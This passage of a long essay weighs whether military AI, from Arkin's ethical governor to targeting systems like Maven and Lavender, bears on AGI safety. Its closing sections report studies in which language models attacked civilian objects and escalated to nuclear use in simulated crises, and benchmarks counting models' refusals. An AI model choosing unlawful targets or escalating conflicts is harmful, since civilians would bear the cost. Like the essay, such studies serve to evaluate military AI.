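Some evidence suggests that governments think this way. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told commanders in a memo that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". According to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Department of War (2026) wanted first demonstrations of its leading AI projects within six months. These projects include AI-powered swarms and "battle management agents",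 according to the *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a later strategy for warships and Marine units makes the same trade-off. Hegseth may have been using "alignment" loosely, and none of this shows that anyone has handed over decisions to retaliate, but it fits the steps about speed and distrust quite well.

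Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that robots would save soldiers' lives. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, compared that benefit with the added risk of nuclear war. He assumed that a nuclear war would kill between one and seven billion people in its first year, and that the probability of one over the next few decades was between 0.5 and 20 percent. If autonomous weapons raised that probability by a tenth, the expected number of additional deaths would be between 500,000 and about 150 million.

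In the comment thread *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a critic replied that a rise of a tenth was too pessimistic. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, so if automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save some 650,000 lives in thirty years. Even on Aguirre's lowest figures, a 13 percent relative rise in the probability of nuclear war would cancel out those saved lives. On the averages the critic suggested, four billion deaths and a 10 percent probability, a rise of 0.16 percent would be enough. Nobody can estimate the effect of autonomous weapons that precisely, so the number of soldiers' lives saved can't settle the question.

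Someone who separates the two fields can accept all this and argue that it justifies studying military AI policy but doesn't make Arkin's governor useful against a misaligned general system. The governor probably couldn't even stop a flash war, since returning fire at a missile battery may not break any rule if the robot's sensors report an attack.

The answer is right about the governor, but it does not refute the race argument. AGI safety researchers need to know who might deploy an unsafe system and why they might not wait for a better one. A hospital will probably accept a safety check that adds two seconds to every decision, but an army may switch the check off if it expects to lose because of the delay.

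### Weapons treaties as practice for AGI

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warned that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". It predicted that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and warlords, and called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. An early count by the Future of Life Institute (2015) listed 2,981 AI and robotics researchers among 20,171 signatories. The letter did not mention AGI.

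Aguirre made that connection five years later, for readers who worried about AGI but thought autonomous weapons were a minor issue. He argued that governing AGI would require rival powers to cooperate, and that the institutions for this would take time and groundwork to build. Bodies such as the OECD leave out military questions to make agreement easier, so they get no practice with the rivalries that would matter most in an AGI race. Autonomous weapons raise those military questions now. Aguirre also thought these weapons were so unpopular, and had so few strong interest groups behind them, that they offered the easiest available "win" in cooperation between military powers.

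The critic in the comments doubted this, arguing that defence companies could start lobbying for the weapons and that governments might find it easier to agree on supercomputers or civilian AI. The critic also argued that a complete ban would waste the chance to learn how to build such systems safely, which is what people want for AGI, and wasn't sure that the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, had taught anyone much about coordinating on AGI. Aguirre replied, convincingly, that agreement on something armies don't care about would prove little. Aguirre also called the Biological Weapons Convention a better comparison, but this is less reassuring, since that convention has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

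Jungherr and colleagues' survey has since cast doubt on the claim about unpopularity, and the weapons' usefulness is a bigger obstacle to a ban. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) would ideally like a full ban on weapons that kill without direct human involvement. But they concede in their conference slides that such weapons are too useful for a ban to get enough support. They observe that the weapons states do ban tend to be both inhumane and not very effective.

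Enforcement is hard too. Another speaker at Goertzel's 2009 event wanted a treaty banning lethal decisions by AI. Goertzel objected that adversaries would never open their robots' software to one another. He also asked what a ban would achieve if a robot could still decide to enter a situation where killing was the only rational choice.

Solving the inspection problem for drones might not help much with AGI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an advanced military drone whose onboard computer performs 100 trillion operations per second, while American export controls on chips at the time began at 4,800 trillion. Inspectors can't easily find such small computers or tell them apart from those in civilian robots. Training a leading general-purpose model takes a large data center, which is much harder to hide, so states might be able to police AGI even if they can't police drones.

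Governments would also have different motives for limiting AGI. An army's autonomous weapons mostly endanger other people, but a misaligned AGI could harm the government that built it, so even a selfish government has some reason to want limits. The failure in November 2026 to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons is therefore discouraging, but fairly weak evidence about AGI. Success would have been stronger evidence, because the great powers would have given up something they wanted.

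The separatist's answer does little to weaken Aguirre's main claim, which is about governments and would hold even if the governor did not work on an AGI. AGI safety researchers who study treaties have good reason to follow the talks in Geneva, though those who study only software do not need to.

Aguirre suggests that building a weapon that obeys the law may be "AGI-complete", or as hard as building an AGI. If so, an army would need an AGI before it could have a lawful robot, and would then have to control that AGI. Battlefield ethics would therefore not be an easy special case.

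He also claims that commanders want a weapon to be predictable, but that an enemy can exploit this predictability. An enemy that knew Arkin's rule about cemeteries could park its convoys in them. People already use such tricks against human soldiers, but a fixed rule makes them more reliable. Armies would then be tempted to replace clear rules with flexible judgment, which would make their robots harder for everyone to predict. The two fields share this technical problem, and the separatist's answer does not resolve it.

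### Near-term and long-term AI

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, divided AI experts into "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who care more about future AI that could transform the world. He cited Arkin's work on military robots as an example of presentist concerns. Baum considered the dispute a waste of effort and wanted everyone who cared about AI's effects on society to work together and win over colleagues who pursued AI only for its intellectual interest. A roboticist used to asking about the effects of armed drones might keep asking such questions when AI became far more capable. Officials who learned about AI from current problems would also be better prepared for later ones.

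In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain they are and how extreme they might be. They list autonomous weapons among the usual examples of near-term issues. These weapons use existing AI, but an arms race could last for decades and a flash war could kill millions. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect problems like this, in which current systems have lasting effects.

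They also show how the labels lead people to misread each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon.

These are good arguments against dismissing a problem because of its date, but Sotala and Yampolskiy's reason was the constrained setting, which has more to do with what the AI can do than with when it arrives. They could accept all four of Prunkl and Whittlestone's distinctions and still keep their footnote.

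Baum's narrower claim, that some technical research is useful for any AI, is more convincing. His example is a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of its problems is how to keep a system reliable in conditions unlike those of its training. Armed robots have this problem too. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. A general system that behaved well in tests and badly after its release would fail in a similar way, with much more at stake. But this research concerns the robot's perception, which Arkin's governor takes as given, so it offers little reason to study the governor itself.

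### The cost to AI research

In their 2024 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume, in Arkin's favor, that autonomous weapons meet basic ethical standards and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do. They still expect the weapons to harm AI research, and they consider this a nearer danger than AGI because it requires fewer assumptions about future technology.

Once armies depend on autonomous weapons, the argument goes, governments will treat machine learning as a critical defence technology. They may then censor papers, restrict researchers' travel and draw universities into weapons work. The United States has already refused visas to some Chinese researchers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think such measures are futile as well as cruel, because the software and expertise have already spread. They cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who became the father of China's rocket programme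 after the United States expelled him early in the Cold War.

The 2025 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues keeps its distance both from campaigners for human control and from people who worry mainly about AGI. It asks for AI researchers to help write the rules for weapons that rely on modern AI, and makes five proposals:

- States should ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight.
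- They should also ban "AI generals" that give orders to human soldiers.
- Governments should agree on international standards for testing AI weapons, and keep updating them.
- International law should make clear when a data center or AI model that serves both civilians and an army becomes a lawful target.
- Universities and companies should publish their own rules for keeping civilian and military research apart.

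These are sensible concerns for AI researchers, but they give an AGI safety researcher the weakest reason to study battlefield robots. Four of the five would make sense even if nobody ever built an AGI, and the ban on AI generals probably would too. The two groups may even want opposite things. The 2024 paper criticises calls from leading AI researchers, citing Yoshua Bengio among others, for the kind of research restrictions that some people see as protection against dangerous AI. One practical worry still applies to safety researchers. They also need to publish and work with colleagues abroad, and both would be harder if governments treated their field as a branch of weapons science.

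In their 2024 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues urge AI researchers to resist the use of large pretrained models in autonomous weapons, because general abilities would make it easier for the weapons to fight without people nearby. They expect specialised models to be easier to perfect and to fit into existing military doctrine. An army that took this advice would keep its weapons narrow, so Sotala and Yampolskiy's reason for leaving them out would still apply.

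## Whether machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers

Even an army that uses only narrow AI in its weapons needs them to tell combatants from civilians. Arkin thinks robots could eventually do this, and follow the rest of the laws of war, better than soldiers do. Nobody has good figures to test his claim, either for how often soldiers break those laws or for how often robots would break them in the same situations.

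### The 2006 survey of troops in Iraq

Arkin takes his most recent evidence about soldiers from the US Army. Between August 28 and October 3, 2006, a team of mental health specialists collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. The survey was the first in its series to include questions about battlefield ethics. The team reported its findings in the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006).

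About 10 percent of the respondents reported mistreating noncombatants, and 17 percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Some of the other answers, as Arkin quotes them, were:

| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
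| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

The published figures don't entirely agree. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, list 13 percent of the same soldiers as having needlessly damaged property, which is more than the 10 percent for mistreatment of all kinds. They also put the share of soldiers willing to report a killing at 44 percent, while the table above implies 55 percent. Perhaps the two teams treated blank answers differently.

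The survey is shocking, but it contains very little about unlawful killing. Wood (2007) reports in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that "mistreating" meant stealing from noncombatants, needlessly damaging property, or hitting or kicking someone. None of the published questions asked whether respondents had killed a civilian. The 17 percent figure measures an opinion, and a marine who holds that opinion may only mean that he searches everybody. Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, told reporters that troops were "not acting on those thoughts". That may be true of torture, but it is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who admitted mistreating people or their property.

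The sample wasn't random either. HuffPost reported that, according to officials, they had chosen the units exposed to the most combat, so the percentages don't describe American troops in Iraq as a whole. They may still suit Arkin's purposes, since his robots would be doing the fighting. Anonymity probably made people more honest, and so did asking only about damage or blows "when it was not necessary". Warner and colleagues say this wording was deliberately somewhat subjective. But it also meant that a soldier who thought it necessary to kick a prisoner could truthfully answer no.

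The survey also counts soldiers rather than decisions, which is an even bigger problem for Arkin's comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that one soldier in ten mistreated one person during eight months in Iraq, and that every soldier dealt with ten civilians a day. Ten soldiers would together have had 24,000 encounters and mistreated one person. A classifier that is right 95 percent of the time would make 1,200 mistakes in the same number of encounters. This comparison is unfair to the classifier, because the survey leaves out soldiers' honest mistakes, such as firing at a car that turned out to hold a family. Still, nobody can convert "10 percent of troops" into an error rate that a robot would have to beat.

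Arkin also cites a 1975 study of Vietnam veterans. It found that all the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 percent of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. He calls these numbers staggering, but they include both witnesses and perpetrators, and a whole company can witness a single murder.

The evidence does support him on one point. If about half of troops wouldn't report a comrade for killing an innocent person, official records must miss some of these killings. The true rate is unknown but probably higher than the number of prosecutions suggests.

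Arkin lists a dozen motives for killing civilians, including revenge, recklessness, collective punishment and ethnic cleansing, and calls such thinking alien to artificial intelligence. That is fair for revenge, but ethnic cleansing is usually a policy, and a government that wanted it could write its robots' rules to carry it out.

### What an hour of training changed

Arkin doubts that training can do much to make people obey the law in battle. The Army soon had some evidence on this. After a second survey in 2007 found much the same conduct, an American general in Iraq ordered ethics training for every soldier under his command. Leaders showed their own subordinates clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed them, for a total of 60 to 90 minutes.

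Warner and colleagues compared anonymous answers from 397 soldiers in one brigade before the training with answers from 421 of its soldiers a few months after. Reports of needless damage to property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent. Reports of hitting or kicking noncombatants fell from 6.1 to 3.3 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The share who said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person rose from 42 to 64 percent.

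The study had no control group, and soldiers may have given the answers their commanders had just taught them. But the second group had seen somewhat more combat, which should have made its conduct worse. The study is too weak to show that training solves the problem, but it makes Arkin's pessimism look premature. A robot that behaved better than the troops of 2006 might not behave better than troops who had received an hour and a half of discussion-based training.

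The evidence better supports his view that combat itself worsens soldiers' conduct. The Los Angeles Times article *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that soldiers in the 2006 survey who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to hit or kick a noncombatant. When Warner and colleagues accounted for combat experience in their later sample, post-traumatic stress no longer predicted mistreatment, but combat experience still did. Only 28 soldiers in that analysis had mistreated anyone, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of post-traumatic stress.

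### Marshall's firing figures

Arkin also draws on S.L.A. Marshall, an American army historian. Marshall claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that only about 15 percent of infantrymen in the Second World War fired at the enemy during an engagement, though about 80 percent had the opportunity. Arkin describes the source as interviews with 400 men, but Marshall wrote of about 400 infantry companies, which would have been tens of thousands of men.

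In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller argued that Marshall had probably made the figure up. He found none of the necessary statistics in Marshall's surviving notebooks, and an officer who had accompanied Marshall to many interviews didn't remember him asking who had fired. Robert Engen later went through questionnaires Canadian officers completed during the same war and found little sign of soldiers failing to shoot. Some writers still think Marshall noticed something real, even if he never counted it.

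Arkin's argument is about whether soldiers fight lawfully, so it doesn't need the figure, which is about whether they fight at all. If anything, the figure would count against him, because an army in which most soldiers are reluctant to fire is less likely to shoot people by mistake, and a robot would not have that reluctance unless somebody programmed it in.

### Sharkey's objection

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argued in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that robots lacked three things they would need to tell combatants from civilians. Their sensors and vision software were not good enough. Nobody could give them a usable definition of a civilian, because the Geneva Conventions leave a lot to common sense and their 1977 protocol defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants. Robots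 also did not understand what people around them were doing or why.

Sharkey describes American marines who were about to fire on insurgents in an alley when they saw that the men were carrying a coffin. The marines lowered their guns, took off their helmets and let the men pass. This was more than the law required, so the story is better evidence that soldiers can be decent than that they are accurate.

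Sharkey made a similar point about proportionality. The easy problem, as he calls it, is choosing the bomb that does the least damage around a target, and a computer can help with that. The hard problem is deciding whether the target is worth any civilian deaths at all. No sensor can detect military advantage, so Arkin has a person enter it in advance.

In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) notes that people, too, find it very hard to tell fighters from civilians when the fighters wear no uniform. Spiegel thinks robots might one day be statistically better soldiers.

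Part of Sharkey's objection is out of date. A current general-purpose model that can interpret images would very likely recognise a coffin and infer a funeral, though it may not fit on the small computer of a cheap drone. But much of what makes someone a lawful target isn't visible. A man in jeans walking down a street may have planted a bomb an hour ago or may have been buying bread, and he could look the same in either case. When soldiers learn the difference, they learn it from informers, intercepted calls and weeks of patrolling the same street. A robot could receive some of that information too, but its accuracy would then depend on the informers as much as on its sensors.

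Arkin conceded in 2012 that the technology wasn't yet good enough, so his disagreement with Sharkey is largely about whether better technology would be.

### When most people in view are civilians

A high accuracy rate can also be misleading. In an invented example, a drone watches a town and sees 20,000 people, of whom 1,000 are combatants. Its classifier is right 95 percent of the time for each group. It therefore flags 950 combatants, but it also flags 5 percent of the 19,000 civilians, which is another 950 people, so half of those it flags are civilians.

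In general, if p is the share of combatants, s the probability of flagging a combatant and f the probability of flagging a civilian, the probability that a flagged person really is a combatant is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

A stricter threshold lowers f, but it also lowers s. The second and third rows below assume two such trade-offs.

| Threshold | Combatants flagged | Combatants missed | Civilians flagged | Civilians among those flagged |
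|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (s = 95%, f = 5%) | 950 | 50 | 950 | 50% |
| Stricter (s = 80%, f = 1%) | 800 | 200 | 190 | 19% |
| Very strict (s = 50%, f = 0.1%) | 500 | 500 | 19 | 4% |

At the very strict setting, the drone misses half of the enemy and still flags 19 civilians. If two looks were independent, requiring the original classifier to flag someone both times would bring civilians down to 5 percent of those flagged. In practice, if a farmer's hoe resembles a rifle from one angle, the software may well misclassify him from the next angle too.

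Location matters as much as the threshold. In a trench where 95 percent of the people are combatants, the original classifier would be wrong about fewer than 3 in every 1,000 people it flagged.

Arkin's governor partly avoids this problem, because its threshold applies to the robot's certainty about a particular target, not to the classifier's average accuracy. In the town, a well-calibrated system would assign a typical flagged person a certainty of only 0.5, and the governor would hold fire. But if engineers had calibrated the system on pictures in which half of the people were combatants, it would assign the same person a certainty of 0.95, which would meet a threshold of 0.95. The software can't correct for this without a rough estimate of how many combatants to expect, which may not be available in a guerrilla war.

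The same arithmetic applies to human soldiers. A soldier who was right 95 percent of the time and fired whenever he thought he saw an enemy would hit as many civilians as combatants in that town.

### Automated target recognition in the field

Most of the recent evidence from real wars concerns whether weapons hit their targets, not whether they choose lawful ones. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance had raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. In these attacks, a pilot typically still picks the target and judges whether it is lawful, while the software keeps the drone on course when jamming cuts the radio link.

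The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia chose its own exact target, but nothing in Kramer's account suggests that its software checked who was standing nearby. Even if it had recognised propane tanks perfectly, it would have been no safer for the people at the gas station.

Bloomberg published a rare direct comparison in February 2024. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, did so about 60 percent of the time. In snow, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. These numbers are nearly three years old, and the software has probably improved a lot since. They also leave out how often the soldiers or the software mistook a truck for a tank.

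The best-known figure for human targets comes from the Israeli magazine +972, also in 2024. Its sources in Israeli intelligence said that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, which would be some 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Officers approved the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, but the same sources said the officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each.

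These cases show that armies will use target recognition well before it meets the standard Arkin set. They don't refute his argument, because he never proposed putting software of this quality in charge of a weapon.

### Moral choices that no program can always get right

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) argues that some limits would remain however good the technology became. In its main example, an engineer with a criminal past delivers software to control a railway switch. The software might contain hidden code that will one day send a train into a group of workers. A robot with the complete source code must detain her if the software is malicious and release her if it isn't. There is always one right answer, and the robot has all the information needed to find it.

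They show that no program can get every such case right, using Alan Turing's result on the halting problem. If a program A could always tell whether any program B eventually stops on a given input, one could write a program A′ that takes a program B and uses A to check whether B stops when given its own code. A′ then runs forever if B would stop, and stops if B would run forever. When given its own code, A′ would therefore stop exactly when it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so A can't exist.

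The problem remains even if the switch software is guaranteed to finish quickly. Englert and colleagues build a program that simulates the first n steps of B, where n is the length of the input, and carries out the harmful instruction only if B stops within those steps. This program always finishes quickly, but some input triggers the harm if and only if B eventually stops. A robot that could recognise every harmful program could therefore solve the halting problem.

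In the military version, terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving convoys. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles and inspect their code. They must destroy a convoy if and only if its code is malicious.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that every program fails on some cases, which may differ from one program to another. For any single convoy, either a program that always prints "malicious" or one that always prints "harmless" gives the right answer. The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real autopilot has a finite number of possible states, so one could in principle check them all, though in practice there are far too many. Englert and colleagues themselves say that the hard cases might be rare and artificial.

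A soldier in the drone's place would face the same code and would surely do worse. Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about human beings. Arkin does, so their proof would refute his claim only if people could reliably solve cases that no program can, and the number of bugs in ordinary software suggests they can't.

The proof doesn't rule out a robot that tests the code on one input after another and attacks only if it finds one that triggers the harm. Such a robot would never destroy a harmless convoy. It would sometimes go on testing forever, or until the malicious convoy had crashed, so all its errors would be failures to act. Arkin gave his governor the same cautious bias.

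The proof does rule out a guarantee of perfect conduct in every possible case, but Arkin never offered one. Englert and colleagues worry, plausibly, that governments would misuse the proof to excuse a war crime as an unfortunate but "provably" unavoidable exception. Their most useful suggestion is that manufacturers should have to supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. This is feasible because a manufacturer can write its program to make such a proof possible, whereas the robot in the example has to judge whatever code it finds. But somebody still has to write the specification, and a proof checker can't use "attack only combatants" until somebody defines a combatant in terms of what the sensors record.

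### A fair comparison

Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) note in *Robots in War* that programming a robot to comply with the laws of war may be less straightforward than it first appears. Checking whether it complies better than soldiers do is also difficult, because testers would have to put soldiers and machines in the same situations, with the same rules of engagement, and know afterwards who had really been a combatant.

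A test comparing robots with soldiers would have to count both attacks on civilians and missed combatants, because a robot that never fired would kill no civilians. A missed combatant may go on to kill soldiers, or the civilians they were protecting. The fairest method would be to adjust the robot's threshold until it missed as many combatants as the soldiers did, and then compare how many civilians each had attacked. If the robot had attacked fewer, Arkin would be right for situations of that kind, though a result from open desert would be weak evidence of how the robot would perform in a crowded market.

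Testers should compare the robot with a well-trained drone pilot, who has the same sensors and is in no personal danger, rather than with the frightened infantryman of the 2006 survey. They should also test a pilot advised by the robot's software, since the two together might do better than either alone.

Some parts of the law have no agreed answers against which a robot could be tested. In an experiment published in 2020, the philosopher Daniel Statman and colleagues asked military and academic experts to judge proportionality, and their answers varied widely. A test could still measure whether a robot's judgments fell within the range of the experts' answers, but not whether the robot was right.

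In an exercise comparing soldiers with robots, the stress of combat would be hard to reproduce because the soldiers would know that nobody was trying to kill them. They would therefore seem to behave better than they do in war. The robots would also have an unfair advantage unless the testers hired people to deceive them, for instance by hiding rifles under coats or pretending to surrender.

Finally, the test would have to be very large. If a robot encountered 3,000 civilians and attacked none, the testers could be about 95 percent confident that its error rate was below one in 1,000, provided that the encounters were independent and typical of combat. To be as confident that the rate was below one in 24,000, the figure in the earlier illustration, they would need about 72,000 encounters without a mistake. No army could stage that many, so most of the evidence would have to come from recordings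 of real operations where investigators later established who the people were.

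## Whether military AI is still a narrow and constrained case

A fair test of Arkin's robot would measure how well it distinguishes soldiers from civilians, which is a narrow task. Nearly all military AI was narrow in 2015, when Sotala and Yampolskiy set battlefield ethics aside as a constrained special case. Armies have since begun to use general-purpose models too, mostly to read intelligence, draft plans and propose targets.

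### Drones that home in and models that plan

Weapons that choose their own targets are still simple. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia could only recognise a few kinds of object, and most Ukrainian guidance software follows a target the pilot has picked. Neither could summarise a report or suggest a different plan.

American military headquarters use much more general systems, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several. Defense Llama is a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted in 2024 to analyse adversaries and propose alternative plans, which the military calls "courses of action". Anthropic's Claude has been available on classified networks since November 2024, partly for summarising intelligence. Thunderforge, a 2025 project by Scale AI, Microsoft and the weapons company Anduril, uses language models to draft operations plans and orders and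 test them in simulated battles. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon also signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for AI agents to help with military work, including planning and targeting.

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines narrow AI with AI that has broader uses. Some of its software recognises objects such as tanks in images. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes other AI in Maven that helps analyse intelligence and rank potential targets, and predicts that language models will play a growing part in such work. In 2025, Drinkall could only infer that Maven used language models.

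| System | What the AI does | Where a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia drone (narrow) | Finds an object of a given type and steers into it | Before launch, by choosing the gas station |
| Ukrainian guidance software (narrow) | Follows the target after the radio link fails | On the screen, by picking the target |
| Defense Llama (general-purpose) | Analyses the enemy and proposes plans | When a commander chooses a plan |
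| Thunderforge (general-purpose) | Drafts plans and orders and simulates the results | When staff review the drafts |
| Maven (mixed) | Combines intelligence and ranks potential targets | When officers approve a strike |

American forces relied on Maven in the war against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) also credits AI with helping to find and choose targets. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, though officers had longer for each because many teams worked at once and presumably prepared some strikes before the war. Still, former officials told O'Connor that the people behind these systems may be unable to keep up.

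It isn't clear that faster targeting has spared civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early American experiments with military AI reduced harm in Somalia, where civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction. This doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, since other things may have changed at the same time. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. That remark doesn't show what part AI played in choosing the school.

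General-purpose models are also easy to turn to new uses, unlike software that only recognises propane tanks. According to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*, an adversary linked to Iran used Claude to try to target American naval forces.

### Knowing the law and applying it

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers sent eight language models 322 requests that openly invited violations of the laws of war, such as requests for advice on attacking civilians. Most models refused more than 90 percent of them, and the best, including GPT-4o, refused more than 98 percent. Such open requests are the easiest kind of case, though. A staff officer is more likely to ask for a plan to take a town, and the model then has to detect, without being told, that the plan endangers a hospital.

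*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations, using 519 multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 percent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0.

Some of the questions were fairly easy. One was about an important target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians, and its two wrong answers were that any civilian death makes the attack unlawful and that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. Another was about a senior officer's financial disclosure form. A high score mostly shows that a model can recognise a rule once somebody has raised the subject.

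Johns and colleagues count every refusal as a failure, including a few that words such as "engage" seem to have triggered. Arkin, by contrast, designed his governor on the assumption that doing nothing is the safe output. That assumption suits an armed drone, but an officer who asks an AI system how to treat prisoners needs an answer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, came closer to real staff work. They gave nine models 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, without the names of the countries, and asked for a tactical decision. The scenarios contained legal problems such as human shields, heritage sites and military targets next to protected buildings. Seven of the nine models did as follows:

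| Model | Legal constraints noticed | Decisions within the law | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Models that identified more of the constraints also broke fewer of them, so Li and colleagues think most violations came from failing to identify that a rule applied. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27 percent. The three commercial models refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the equally violent scenarios from the former Soviet Union.

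Three of the nine language models tested also graded the answers, using checklists that military lawyers had written. The graders included the model that came first, so the exact order at the top is not very reliable. The gap between the large and small models is much too wide for this overlap to explain.

Drinkall had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 direct countries through 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also chose strikes with greater civilian harm as a crisis went on, with the average casualty score rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

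GPT-4o refused nearly all openly unlawful requests and answered 95 percent of the legal questions correctly, but it still attacked civilian objects in a simulated war. Drinkall's list of possible actions included such targets, and a real planning tool might leave them out. Even so, a model that answers legal questions correctly can still produce unlawful plans.

### Simulated crises

Other experiments have tested whether language models make a crisis worse. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and a version of Llama 2, make decisions for different countries, while another model worked out the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally turned to violence or nuclear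 weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action, which could be different. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

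Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. These figures include games that reached higher levels, such as threats of a strategic strike, so some of the games may have involved no nuclear explosion. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing.

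Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models for advice instead. Eight models each answered 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM). Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time.

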